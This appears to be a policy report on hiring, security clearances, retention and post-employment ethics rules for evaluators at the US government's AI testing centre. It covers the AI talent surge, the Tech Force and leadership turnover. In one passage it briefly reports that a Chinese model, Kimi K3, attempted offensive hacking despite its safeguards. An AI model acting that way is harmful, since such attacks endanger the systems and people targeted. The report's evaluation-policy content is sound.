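
CISA has hired people faster than the government can clear them. In September 2026, about 250 people it had screened and hired were still waiting for clearances, acting director Nick Andersen told reporters (Smalley, 2026, *CISA head says agency must change quickly*). The agency helps run the classified tests of models' hacking abilities, but most of these recruits were probably hired for other work. Andersen's priorities were operational teams and regional staff (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*).

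CISA badly needed the 250 recruits. *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026) reports that nearly 1,000 CISA employees had been fired or had quit since President Trump took office. In June 2026, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said the agency was "about half-staffed" and promised to refill about 600 jobs. The recruits would fill about 40 percent of those jobs. If none of them could start without a clearance, CISA would lose about 21 person-years of work for each month they waited.

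Geller (2026) reported in *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* that the new employees would rebuild core teams. But the total does not show how long each person had been waiting, and some may have found other jobs before their clearances arrived. CISA's parent department already uses preliminary determinations heavily. It roughly doubled the number for its most deeply investigated jobs between April and June, so it can evidently start people early, at least for some work.

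The center hires far fewer people, but it could have the same problem. If it fills ten cyber jobs in one month after a long hiring pause, all ten recruits will wait together, and its existing cleared staff will have to do the classified work until the first recruit is cleared. The center should submit the most urgent cases first and give the other recruits unclassified projects that will last at least six months.

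### From offer to first classified test

Suppose the center has resumed hiring and the engineer accepts a tentative offer on January 4, 2027. The job is special-sensitive from the beginning, and nothing in the engineer's background needs unusual attention.

| Step | Faster case (days) | Slower case (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire and initiation | 20 | 51 |
| Background investigation | 67 | 97 |
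| Adjudication | 38 | 126 |
| SCI approval and briefing | 14 | 45 |
| Classified computer account and practice test | 14 | 30 |
| **Total** | **153** | **349** |

The first three rows use the published averages.

- *Questionnaire and initiation.* The faster case uses the contractors' 20 days. The slower one adds the 15 days that GAO found missing from the official clock to the 36 days at the General Services Administration.
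- *Background investigation.* The faster case uses the average for the fastest 90 percent of cases in the spring of 2026, and the slower one uses the contractors' average.
- *Adjudication.* The whole process took 148 days across all agencies in early 2026. Subtracting 90 days for the investigation and 20 for initiation leaves 38. The slower case uses the contractors' 126 days, which may be too pessimistic for Commerce.

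The last two rows are guesses, because the government publishes no averages for them.

The engineer runs a first classified test in early June 2027 in the faster case and a few days before Christmas in the slower one. If the investigation is among the slowest tenth and takes 217 days, the slower case takes 469 days in total, which delays the test until well into April 2028.

The engineer could start unclassified work much sooner, perhaps in mid-February with a preliminary determination, if the center first designated the job as high-risk public trust. But if the center then raised the designation on the first day of work, the deeper investigation and every later step, including the first classified test, would start about six weeks later than in the table. The center would gain several months of unclassified work, which is worth the delay unless it urgently needs another cleared person. The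 new investigation tiers should reduce this delay.

These delays matter more under Executive Order 14409, because the government's early access to a new model lasts at most 30 days. If an access window opens on June 1, 2027, the engineer in the faster case is ready on June 6 and can use most of it. In the slower case, the engineer misses the window by more than five months.

To have the engineer ready on June 1 even in the slower case, the center would have needed an accepted offer by June 17, 2026, about two weeks after President Trump signed the order. In the faster case, the deadline is December 30, 2026.

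The center therefore cannot wait for a developer to offer access before hiring someone to test the model. Even a person with a current clearance would arrive too late, since CAISI's February 2026 job notice alone was open for 20 days. If the center is short of cleared staff when a testing window opens, its best chance is to borrow an evaluator from another federal agency who already has a clearance and needs no new appointment. Before a developer offers access, the center should agree on the terms of such loans and ask the lending agency to confirm each person's clearance and SCI access.

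## The 2023–2024 AI talent surge and its successor

Since 2023, the White House has twice tried to hire hundreds of AI and software experts. President Biden's National AI Talent Surge brought in about 250 people in its first year. President Trump's US Tech Force had about 500 people at work by November 2026. Both programs used the hiring tools that an evaluation team would use, but mainly to recruit people who build or run technology inside agencies.

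### What Executive Order 14110 required

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Its hiring provisions launched the surge and created an AI and Tech Talent Task Force. They gave much of the practical work to OPM, which had to make it easier to appoint AI staff, advise agencies on pay, and set up a working group on recruiting technologists.

The White House deputy chief of staff for policy convened the Task Force with the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the Office of Management and Budget. Its other members came from OPM, GSA, the Presidential Personnel Office, and the councils of agency personnel, data and AI chiefs. Agencies and fellowship programs still chose and appointed the recruits.

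OPM acted within about two months, according to Government Executive's *OPM authorizes hiring flexibilities for AI* (2024). It issued the government-wide direct hire authority for AI jobs, which agencies can still use. It also let agencies make temporary Schedule A appointments of up to four years for staff who would help carry out the order.

The government met the order's early deadlines. GAO's *Agencies Are Implementing Management and Personnel Requirements* (2024) examined 13 requirements on AI management and talent due by the end of March 2024 and found that agencies had fully implemented all of them. But many of these were administrative steps, such as organizing the Task Force, so the result is little evidence that agencies hired better people or hired them faster.

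### Fellowships, agency hiring and shared lists

The AI and Tech Talent Task Force set up a single web page where AI specialists could look for federal jobs and supported online and in-person career fairs. Three existing programs increased their hiring, and agencies also recruited on their own. The table gives the figures from the Task Force's *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (2024).

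| Route | Typical recruit | Rise in AI applicants | Hired by March 31, 2024 | Planned, April–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Digital Service | Senior technologist at a White House unit that helps agencies | 2,325% | 1 | 7 |
| Presidential Innovation Fellows | Senior technologist who advises an agency for a year | 604% | 21 | 13 |
| US Digital Corps | Early-career technologist on a two-year fellowship that leads to a permanent job | 176% | 0 | 52 |
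| Agencies' own hiring | Any level | About 200% | More than 150 | Not given |

The Department of Homeland Security's AI Corps was the best-known example of an agency hiring for itself. The department used direct-hire authority to recruit 50 AI technologists for work on air travel, border security, cyber defense and countering child sexual exploitation.

At the career fairs, agencies could screen candidates and sometimes make tentative offers on the spot. At one fair in the fall of 2023, 32 agencies advertised about 100 jobs, not all of which involved AI, to 4,500 people. The agencies later made more than 100 hires.

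Agencies could also hire from shared applicant lists. In August 2024 the White House budget office and OPM told agencies to check existing lists before advertising a job. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Successful Pooled Hiring Starts With Diving the Deep End*, agencies mostly didn't do this. Some did not trust the first assessment and screened the candidates again, which created more work than if each agency had recruited separately. Others asked for a list and then hired slowly, or their needs changed before they hired anyone.

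### How many people the surge hired

By March 31, 2024, agencies and the three programs had together hired at least 172 people. The total had passed 200 by late July, according to Government Executive (2024). The Institute for Law & AI puts it at around 250 from October 2023 to October 2024.

The Task Force expected roughly 250 hires by the summer of 2024 and more than 500 additional hires between September 2024 and September 2025, for a full goal of about 750. CDO Magazine's *White House Achieves 200 AI Hires in Push for 500 by 2025* (2024) describes 200 hires as nearly half of the goal, but they were just over a quarter of it. Agencies also reported that they needed 350 people beyond those they planned to hire. These numbers exclude the Defense Department, which separately planned to hire more than 9,000 people by the end of fiscal year 2025.

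The count covered people in "AI and AI-enabling" jobs, including data scientists and software engineers but also lawyers, privacy specialists, economists, program managers and technical recruiters. The two GSA fellowship programs planned to bring in 86 people who would count towards the total, 35 in AI-specific jobs and 51 in AI-enabling ones.

### Evaluators among the surge hires

Most of the jobs that the Task Force and reporters described involved using AI rather than testing advanced models. *Trump Pushes Out AI Experts Hired By Biden* (Bennett, 2025) reports that some of the new staff looked for ways to shorten Social Security wait times, simplify tax filing and help veterans track their medical care. Others wrote policy on how agencies should use AI.

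The Task Force sorted the work into using AI in government, regulating it and supporting research. Evaluating models could have counted as regulation or research support, but the Task Force did not count evaluators separately. It told Biden that new employees "will be ensuring powerful AI models are safe for the public", without saying how many or where. It gave no figure for the AI Safety Institute, and the later totals don't include one.

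The institute opened in November 2023, in the first weeks of the surge, so it probably benefited from the publicity. It did not depend on the new direct hire authority, because NIST had long had its own. Even if the number of people who joined the institute were known, it would be hard to tell how many came because of the surge.

Among the surge's hires, the software engineers and data scientists offer the best evidence of whether these tools work for evaluators, because their skills and outside offers are similar to those of evaluators. The lawyers and program managers are less relevant.

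### What the surge sped up

*Applications* rose quickly. GSA's two fellowship programs received more than 2,500 applications for AI-related jobs in the two weeks after Biden signed the order, or about 29 for each of the 86 places. The Digital Service had 507 applicants with AI-related skills for eight places. The percentage increases in the table are less informative because the Task Force did not publish the earlier numbers, and a large increase can reflect a small starting number.

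A campaign backed by the president could evidently attract many people at government salaries, so a shortage of applicants did not limit these programs. High interest does not prove that the applicants were good, however.

*Selection* may have become faster in some cases. About 30 percent of AI-related job notices in the first months of the surge used direct hire authority. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), which analyzed federal job notices since 2016, found that nearly 33 percent of notices for AI jobs used some form of expedited hiring, compared with 17 percent for other technical jobs. Agencies clearly wanted to hire faster for AI jobs. But these figures don't measure how long hiring took, and most of the early surge notices did not use direct hire authority.

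Hiring seems to have slowed after the first five months. The government hired at least 172 people in that period, or about 34 a month. If the total was 250 by the end of October 2024, it hired only about 11 a month after that. The totals are rounded and agencies reported their own numbers, so the true drop may have been smaller.

One likely explanation is that the early total includes people agencies were already hiring. Ordinary competitive hiring takes about 100 days, according to the Institute for Law & AI, so someone who started in November 2023 had almost certainly applied before Biden signed the order. OPM did not issue the direct hire authority until December 29. The surge can't be credited with those first recruits, although the Task Force counted everyone hired after October 30.

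Agencies were already advertising more AI jobs before the surge. AI-specific job notices rose from 184 in 2021 to 318 in 2024, according to Brookings. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 would probably have increased demand for AI staff even without a presidential order.

A fair test of direct hire would need a comparison group. For example, OPM could have recorded how long it took to fill similar software jobs with and without direct hire, and how supervisors rated both groups a year later. The Task Force's report contains no such comparison, nor any figures on time to hire, declined offers or job performance. The surge shows that a public campaign can attract applicants, but an evaluation team can't tell from it which hiring authority to choose.

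It also exposed a shortage of technical resources that no hiring authority can fix. The Task Force surveyed 161 employees at 36 agencies, and about half said they lacked the data, software or computing power to build, test or audit AI. About half also said there was no clear way to request them. Hiring evaluators faster will not produce results sooner if they lack the computing power to run a model.

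### The dismissals of 2025

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, but his administration still wanted AI specialists. In April 2025, the White House budget director, Russell Vought, told agencies to recruit people with experience designing and deploying AI systems. By then the government had dismissed many of the people it had just hired.

The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting group led at first by Elon Musk, fired hundreds of recently hired technologists, former officials told Bennett. The firings were part of a much larger dismissal of employees who were on probation or had term appointments, and who were the easiest to remove because they had few or no appeal rights. According to Brookings' *How DOGE’s modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* (2026), the dismissals and resignations together shrank the federal workforce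 by about 250,000.

Surge hires' exposure to the mass dismissals of February 2025 depended heavily on their start date. An engineer who joined in January 2024 with a one-year probationary period had completed it by then, but one who joined in May 2024 had not. Some agencies have probationary periods of up to three years, so even their earliest surge hires were exposed. Anyone who started a first federal job in mid-2024 would have been on probation whichever hiring authority the agency had used, so direct hire did not cause this exposure.

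The government also closed or converted several technology teams:

- *The US Digital Service* became the US DOGE Service, and some of its staff lost their jobs.
- *18F*, a technology consultancy inside GSA, closed in March 2025. It had helped to build Direct File, the government's free tax-filing program.
- *The Defense Digital Service* closed after mass resignations.
- *The Office of Transformation*, a technology office at the Social Security Administration, closed in February 2025.

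The Internal Revenue Service had lost more than 2,000 technology workers by June 2025, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Trump admin launches US Tech Force to recruit temporary workers* (2025). FedScoop noted that some Presidential Innovation Fellows were among those dismissed in February. Across the government, almost 20,000 technology employees left during the downsizing, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026). That is about 80 times as many as the surge had hired.

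Officials disagree about whether the layoffs damaged later recruitment. Deirdre Mulligan, who directed the White House's National AI Initiative Office under Biden, predicted that many people would "think twice" about working for the government. OPM director Scott Kupor answered "unequivocally no" when asked whether the layoffs had hurt the government's recruiting pitch, Defense One (2026) reported. The 35,000 early expressions of interest in the Tech Force support Kupor's view for junior engineers, but they are weaker evidence about experienced specialists, who have more to lose if a job ends suddenly.

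### How many surge hires left

The only published estimate comes from Angelica Quirarte, a recruiter who joined the Biden administration in early 2024 and helped hire about 250 AI experts. In April 2025 she told Bennett that about 10 percent of them, or roughly 25 people, still worked for the federal government. Quirarte herself had resigned 23 days into the new administration. She knew many of the recruits, but her figure is an informed guess rather than a count from personnel records. A year later, Brookings concluded that it was still unclear how much of the newly hired talent the government had lost.

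Quirarte's estimate may be too low. In late July 2026 the Digital Corps celebrated the graduation of 71 fellows, its largest class so far. According to *Celebrating the largest-ever U.S. Digital Corps graduating cohort* (Kuang, 2026), 87 percent of them, or about 62 people, were staying in full-time government jobs. The fellowship lasts two years, so most of the fellows must have started in 2024, during the surge.

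The Corps had planned to hire 80 fellows that year, 52 of them for AI or AI-enabling jobs. If the graduates had the same mix, about 46 of the 71 were surge hires. That one program would then have had almost twice as many surge hires as Quirarte, more than a year earlier, thought were left in the whole government. She may not have counted the Corps's fellows, or fewer of them may have had AI jobs than planned.

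The 87 percent figure leaves out fellows who quit or lost their jobs before graduation. GSA reported a two-year retention rate of 97 percent for the first class, which started in 2022, but that may not measure the same thing. Still, the Corps shows that a group of early-career technologists could keep most of its members through 2025. The same may not be true of senior recruits in temporary jobs.

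OPM could settle the question by matching the names of surge hires with payroll records. It would also have to distinguish dismissals from resignations and expired appointments. Innovation Fellows normally serve a year, so many who joined in late 2023 would have left by early 2025 under any president.

### The US Tech Force

OPM launched the US Tech Force on December 15, 2025. The program aimed to recruit about 1,000 technologists a year, mostly early in their careers, to serve for up to two years. It looks for skills in software engineering, AI, cybersecurity, data analysis and technical project management. A smaller number of experienced managers, mainly from partner companies, lead the teams.

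OPM recruits and assesses the candidates. Agencies then choose among them, appoint them under Schedule A and pay for them from their own budgets. Each team reports to the head of its agency or someone the head has chosen.

Tech Force pay was expected to range from $150,000 to $200,000 a year, according to MeriTalk. The upper figure must be rounded, since it is slightly above the General Schedule ceiling. In June 2026 OPM offered agencies Tech Force candidates at GS-14, which pays $143,913 to $187,093 in Washington. A recruit who qualifies only for band III at NIST can earn at most $133,142, so the Tech Force could outbid the center for the same young engineer.

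Partner companies provide nominees, training and mentors, and agree to consider former members for jobs. The program started with about 25 partners. OPM later added nine more, including Cisco, Scale AI and Cognition AI.

The program's rules on leave and stock are unusually generous. Employees nominated by a partner company take unpaid leave or resign, and Kupor wants those on leave to be able to return easily. He also said they would not have to sell their stock, according to FedScoop. The program expects members to keep deferred pay such as unvested stock, but each company has to check whether it must suspend any of that pay during government service. The criminal conflict-of-interest law still applies to all members.

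### Slow placement in 2026

OPM hoped to fill the first cohort of 1,000 as early as the end of March 2026. By late May, agencies had hired 180 to 200 people, but only ten had started work. Tech Force director Kevin Hennecken expected more than 100 to be at work in June and 300 to 500 by the end of the summer, FedScoop reported. About 60 were at work in June. On November 17, Kupor said "just about 500 engineers" were working for agencies, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026).

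The long gap in May between hiring and starting work shows that much of the delay came after selection. In *Current OPM Cross-Government Hiring Actions*, Kupor (2026) told agencies to remove barriers such as unconfirmed funding, slow security paperwork and too few onboarding staff. He also mentioned busy interview panels and disputes over job classification. Schedule A makes selection easier but doesn't remove any of these obstacles.

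Dawn Zimmer, the Energy Department's chief information officer, also complained that recruits took a long time to bring on board. Pete Waterman, who runs the government's security program for cloud services, wrote in an August post that veterans' preference had made Tech Force hiring difficult. GSA temporarily put him on leave after the post. Direct hire would have avoided that problem, since it skips veterans' preference.

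OPM's shared lists had 911 Tech Force candidates in June: 431 software engineers, 209 data analysts and 271 project managers. If all 500 recruits at work in November came from those lists, agencies had hired about 55 percent of the candidates. That would be slightly better than the Presidential Management Fellows program, in which OPM also picked the finalists and agencies did the hiring. Over the ten years before that program ended in 2025, about half of its finalists never got a federal job. But the Tech Force recruits continuously, so some of the 500 may have come from later lists.

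The two campaigns compare as follows:

| | AI talent surge | US Tech Force |
|---|---|---|
| Start | October 2023 | December 2025 |
| Goal | About 750 hires by September 2025 | 1,000 in the first cohort |
| Total after about a year | About 250 hired | About 500 at work |
| Usual length of job | One year to permanent | Up to two years |
| Jobs | AI, plus law, policy, management and recruiting | Software, data, cybersecurity and project management |

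The Tech Force has placed about twice as many people in a similar time, and a larger share of them probably have technical jobs. This doesn't prove that its methods are better, because it recruits for general software work as well as AI. The methods are also much the same. *After year of pushing employees out, OPM embraces familiar recruiting playbook* (Newhouse, 2026) points out that the Biden administration had also used job postings shared by several agencies and special programs for technologists. The 500 recruits replace about 2.5 percent of the technology workers who left.

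Other recruitment has shrunk. Agencies posted only 160 full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise between the start of 2025 and Brookings' analysis in April 2026, about half as many as in 2024 alone. The 2026 class of Innovation Fellows has 17 members at ten agencies, according to Nextgov/FCW's *GSA announces latest cohort of Presidential Innovation Fellows* (2026), compared with 34 planned for 2024.

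### Cybersecurity recruits and model evaluation

The Tech Force has started to form specialized branches. NASA Force began in March 2026, and the Pentagon followed in June with its own version (Graham, 2026, *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ initiative to onboard tech talent*). Kupor said in November that more departments would get their own branches.

Executive Order 14409 also gave OPM until August 1, 2026, to expand the program's hiring of cybersecurity specialists. This provision is in the order's section on defending government computer systems, while a separate section sets up the classified tests of AI models. The new specialists could help with either, and Kupor's November total does not show how many of them agencies have hired.

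No published account identifies a Tech Force member who evaluates advanced models. The program's list of projects covers AI implementation, application development, data modernization and digital services. Agency leaders described similar modernization work at an OPM event. The Institute for Law & AI notes that evaluation is not on the list, but argues that it would fit the program's aims and might attract stronger candidates, since few jobs outside government offer comparable national security experience. Some members may already evaluate models at an agency that does not discuss the work publicly.

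The center could probably use the Tech Force once it can hire again. OPM named the Commerce Department as a participant, so a manager could ask for the list of software engineers instead of publishing a new notice. The center would have to pay the salary. It should also give candidates its own short exercise in repairing a faulty AI test, because the Tech Force's technical assessment is for general software jobs. That would repeat some of the screening but test a skill that the first assessment probably missed.

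Tech Force engineers would best serve the center by building general testing software. This work needs no clearance, and a two-year term leaves little time to wait for one. The center should choose engineers with no stake in the companies it tests and avoid nominees on leave from AI developers, who would have to stay out of much of its work.

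## Keeping evaluators and managing their return to industry

Three people chosen to lead the center have left since February 2025, two of them within three months of each other. The center has also lost staff below that level, but NIST has not published a count.

### Departures since 2025

| Date | Who | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| February 5, 2025 | Elizabeth Kelly, founding director | Left after a year in the job |
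| March 3, 2025 | 73 NIST employees on probation | The Commerce Department dismissed them |
| April 23, 2026 | Collin Burns, chosen as director | Lost the job within days |
| July 20, 2026 | Chris Fall, director | Resigned after three months |
| October 2026 | Three senior officials, not named | The administration planned to move them to the White House |

Kelly oversaw the agreements that let the institute test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release (Insurance Journal, 2025). She left the institute and is now Anthropic's head of beneficial deployments, according to Concordia's *Elizabeth Kelly* profile.

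Some senior people stayed. In 2024 the U.S. Department of Commerce named a leadership team of seven in *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. One of them, the former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano, was still head of AI safety in July 2026, according to Transformer.

There is little evidence about departures among everyone else. ABC News reported in November 2026 that the center had "experienced departures" but gave no number or reasons. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* counts Fall as the third testing chief to leave in about a year, but names only Burns and Fall. Without a count, outsiders can't tell whether turnover is unusual. Five departures a year from a team of about 43 would be unremarkable for a group that relies partly on fixed-term and loaned staff, but 15 would be a serious problem.

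### Why probation exposes a new team

The institute came close to losing most of its staff in February 2025, when the government was dismissing probationary employees across agencies. Axios reported that NIST was preparing to cut 497 people, including 74 postdoctoral researchers. Some employees had already received verbal notice, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025).

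Most of the institute's staff were on probation only because the institute was new (Axios, 2025). It was unclear whether the administration wanted to end their work or had picked the people who were easiest to fire. In *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency*, Meyer (2025) warned that the cuts could end the institute.

A team that grows quickly will have a large share of its staff on probation. Suppose an office hires 40 people at an even pace over 18 months. At the end, the 27 who joined in the past year are still serving a one-year probation. An established office of 40 that replaces four people a year has only four on probation.

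A longer probation makes this worse, and an employee may not know about it in advance. On January 20, 2025, OPM told agencies that excepted-service employees must serve two years of probation. According to AIP, the National Science Foundation's contracts had specified one year for new positions, but the foundation then reclassified the employees. With a two-year probation, all 40 people in the new office would be exposed. Bloomberg Government noted that recently promoted employees were also on probation, so a long-serving engineer who is promoted could be at risk too.

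The Commerce Department dismissed far fewer people than planned. Nextgov's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees* (2025) puts the number at 73, about 15 percent of the 497. Of those dismissed, 42 worked on the government's semiconductor program, and none were technical staff, according to Axios (2025).

The institute's evaluators therefore seem to have kept their jobs, after almost two weeks of expecting to lose them. It is unknown how many began looking for other work in that time. Axios noted that technical staff who leave government can easily find work in the private sector and may not want to return.

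A manager can reduce the damage from a mass dismissal but cannot stop it. Some recruits should come from other federal agencies, because earlier federal service can count towards probation. If each team has at least one such person who can run its tests, the team could keep working after losing its newest members.

### The Collin Burns case

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, to direct the center. By the end of his first week, the department had picked someone else.

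Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026) summarizes the fullest account of the official's departure, which anonymous sources gave to The Washington Post. The Commerce Department's version, which Mitchell reported, differs on almost every point.

| Question | Commerce Department and Mitchell's sources | The Washington Post's sources |
|---|---|---|
| Had Burns started work? | He was still onboarding | Yes, on Monday |
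| Who made the decision? | The department | The White House |
| How did it end? | The department selected Fall instead | Officials asked Burns to resign on Thursday |
| Why? | The department wanted "a different direction" | Officials objected to his work for Anthropic |

Some of these differences are in wording. New employees spend their first days on paperwork, so Burns could have started on Monday and still been onboarding on Thursday. Mitchell's article first said that Burns would leave the center, but a correction withdrew that. The conflicting accounts of who decided, and why, are harder to reconcile.

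The timing makes the objection to Anthropic plausible. The company had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and the Pentagon's head, Pete Hegseth, had declared it a supply chain risk. One of the Post's sources added that some senior White House officials had not heard in advance that Burns had been chosen. MeriTalk went further, reporting that the White House acted after it "realized" that Burns had worked for Anthropic. In either account, the department had not settled the appointment with the White House before Burns arrived.

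Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, wrote that Burns had given up valuable Anthropic stock and moved across the country for the job, and that the country had rewarded him with "a punch in the face". Ball had worked for the same administration, so partisan hostility is an unlikely motive. But he presented the reason for the removal as obvious and did not claim to have witnessed the decision. He also did not say how much stock Burns gave up, or whether Burns sold shares or forfeited unvested ones.

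These accounts include no finding by ethics officials that Burns could not do the job. If he had given up all his Anthropic stock, he no longer had a financial stake in the company. He would still have faced the one-year restriction on matters involving a recent employer, but the department could have authorized him to take part or given those decisions to someone else.

A candidate can sell stock, as Burns could, but can do nothing about political distrust based on where they have worked. An ethics office should not treat that distrust as a conflict of interest, and a candidate should not assume that ethics approval will settle it.

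For senior posts, the manager should therefore get written confirmation that the White House accepts the candidate before the candidate resigns, forfeits stock or moves. This matters less for an ordinary evaluator, whose appointment would rarely reach the White House. But an engineer at Anthropic who followed the Burns case could reasonably ask whether the same thing might happen to them.

### Fall's resignation and the acting director

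Chris Fall, who replaced Burns, had a long government career and no reported ties to an AI developer. He had run the Energy Department's Office of Science and served as acting chief scientist at the Office of Naval Research, according to Johnson's *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months*.

Fall resigned in July 2026, and the department gave no reason. Quartz (2026) reported that a Commerce official said Fall had never been meant to stay long. The department did not mention this when it announced him in April as the center's "next Director". Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in August asking why the White House had "abruptly ousted" both men. But Khanna (2026) also says in the letter that Fall resigned, and cites no evidence that anyone forced him out.

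Arvind Raman, who had taken over as NIST's director three weeks earlier, became acting director of the center. The department expected to announce a permanent director within weeks, but ABC News reported in November that the center still had none.

Raman, the acting director, also runs an agency of more than 3,000 people and has little time for one small team. The bigger problem for recruitment is that an acting director cannot promise much on behalf of a successor. Candidates who ask whether the center will still test unreleased models in two years, or let its researchers publish, need an answer from someone who expects to be in charge then.

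### The publication halt and the White House's role

The center had lost some of its public role before Fall resigned. In May 2026 it removed the details of its testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI from its website without explanation, according to Quartz. In June, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told it to pause its public reports, according to Gizmodo's summary of The Wall Street Journal's reporting. Some officials also thought the new executive order gave another group work the center was already doing.

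The halt had at least one exception in July, when NIST's website carried a preliminary assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 by the center and Britain's AI Security Institute. Khanna cites its finding that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking. He also complains that the center no longer publishes findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, which the administration's own AI Action Plan directed it to study.

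White House involvement in managing the center predates the informal reporting line that former officials described in November. In April, Lutnick invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to manage the center jointly with him, according to the report that Reuters relayed in October. In June, the Office of Senator Budd wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios to ask that the center be allowed to publish, and only copied Lutnick, whose department employs the staff.

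A White House official attributed the move of the three senior officials to coordination problems with the Commerce Department, which the official said had shown that the center's leaders needed to be closer to the White House's decisions on AI. The center would still lose three experienced people, even if all three stayed in government.

### Whether these events have hurt recruitment

The evidence that the loss of directors and the publication halt have driven evaluators away is mostly indirect. None of the reporting on these events identifies an evaluator who quit, or a candidate who declined an offer, because of them. A fall in applications would also be weak evidence, because recruitment is paused.

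The Burns case is the clearest example of harm to a recruit, but it is only one case, at the top of the organization. ABC News's two sources asked for anonymity to protect current staff from repercussions, which is another hint about morale. In July, however, Transformer described the center as still testing advanced models and having some of the strongest technical talent in Washington.

A ban on publishing probably matters more to some candidates than others. A university researcher on loan for two years needs papers to show for that time, so a ban could lead them to turn down the job. An engineer who wants to work on unreleased models, or a former intelligence officer used to secrecy, may hardly care. Before making an offer, the manager should tell each candidate in writing what they can publish, who must approve it and how long approval normally takes.

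Being closer to the White House could also help the center keep evaluators, who may well leave if nobody uses their results. Some observers told ABC News that it might bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. The center has lacked influence. Its staff apparently tested Anthropic's Mythos days before the government blocked the model, but Transformer concluded that the tests had little effect on the decision. In Britain, by contrast, the AI Security Institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI.

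Critics worry that political officials could alter or suppress the center's findings to please the technology industry. There is no public evidence that this has happened, but the publication halt makes it harder to check. The White House also has staffing problems. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported in June that Cairncross's head of policy planned to leave, which would further reduce the administration's technical expertise. It also reported that Cairncross was in a dispute with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent over AI. Evaluators who report to the White House could be drawn into that dispute and have fewer people there who understand their work.

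Closeness to the White House would be more attractive if it came with funding and written terms. An informal arrangement leaves staff unsure whose instructions to follow when NIST and the White House disagree. A formal agreement could give the center direct access to senior officials and still let its scientists decide how to word technical findings.

### Looking for a job while still in government

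Many evaluators will eventually return to industry, and the center recruits some of them on that understanding. The first restrictions begin before they leave.

Federal employees who are *seeking employment* with a company must stay out of particular matters that would affect its finances. Under the federal standards of conduct, an employee can be seeking employment well before a job interview. Sending a résumé counts, and so does any reply to a recruiter other than a refusal. An engineer who tells a recruiter "ask me again when this test is over" has postponed the conversation rather than refused it, and must immediately stop work on that company's models.

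The restriction ends when either side turns the other down, or two months after an employee sends an unsolicited résumé if the company has shown no interest. Once negotiations begin, the criminal conflict-of-interest law also applies. Senior staff who file public financial reports must also notify the ethics office in writing within three business days of starting to negotiate.

An engineer who applies to three developers at once may have almost no tests left to run, so managers should keep a second person ready to take over each important test. They should also make it safe for staff to report a job search early. If managers treat job hunters as disloyal, people will be tempted to keep quiet and carry on testing.

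### The restrictions after leaving

Section 207 of title 18 of the US Code is the main criminal law on what former federal employees may do. It restricts them from contacting the government on someone else's behalf to influence a decision, but it does not forbid them from taking a job with any particular company.

| Restriction | Who it covers | What it covers | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
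| Permanent bar | Anyone who worked personally and substantially on a matter | That matter, before any federal agency or court | As long as the matter lasts |
| Two-year bar | Anyone who had official responsibility for a matter in their last year | That matter, before any federal agency or court | Two years after leaving government |
| One-year bar | Senior staff | Any matter on which they seek official action from their former agency | One year after leaving the senior post |

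The first two bars apply only to matters that involved specific parties, such as a test of one developer's model or an agreement with that developer, so they do not cover a general guideline on AI security. The two-year bar mainly affects managers. A team leader who never looked at a test may still have been responsible for it, and recusal over a conflict of interest does not remove that responsibility.

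Pay usually determines whether someone is senior enough for the one-year bar. The threshold is 86.5 percent of Level II of the Executive Schedule, or $197,220 in 2026, excluding locality pay. The normal federal salary ceiling is $197,200 including locality pay, so evaluators in NIST's ordinary pay bands fall below the threshold. A critical technical expert who earns $292,300 would be above it, so a candidate who negotiates such a salary is probably also accepting an extra year of restrictions.

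Former employees can generally help their new employer behind the scenes. The law also exempts communications that only supply scientific or technical information, if they follow a procedure the agency accepts. The center should set up such a procedure, because a former evaluator may be the best person to explain why a test keeps failing on a developer's system.

*Duties of secrecy* are separate from section 207 and apply even if the person never contacts the government. People with clearances sign a nondisclosure agreement that binds them for life, and those with SCI access must also submit related writing for review before they publish it. The criminal law on disclosure of company secrets by government staff mainly addresses people still in office. After they leave, trade-secret law and any nondisclosure agreement they signed matter more.

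### Joining a developer after testing its model

Suppose an engineer at the center, who has never held a senior post, leads the hacking tests of a developer's unreleased model in March 2027. The developer's recruiter writes to the engineer in April. The engineer replies with interest, stops all work on the developer's models, and joins the developer in July.

| Task at the developer | Likely answer |
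|---|---|
| Build the developer's own hacking tests | Allowed |
| Help colleagues improve the model's safeguards | Allowed, without using secret information |
| Call the center to argue that the March result was wrong | Not allowed |
| Make the same argument to the NSA | Not allowed |
| Sit silently with the developer's team at a meeting about the March result | Probably not allowed |
| Draft the developer's reply to the center, for a colleague to sign and send | Usually allowed, if the engineer is not named as its source |
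| Comment for the developer on a general NIST guideline | Allowed |
| Tell colleagues what the center found in a rival's unreleased model | Not allowed |

A former evaluator who attends a meeting with their old agency takes a risk even if they say nothing, because being there can be an attempt to influence former colleagues. Helping their new employer prepare a reply to the agency is usually allowed, because the law restricts contact with the government, not work inside the company.

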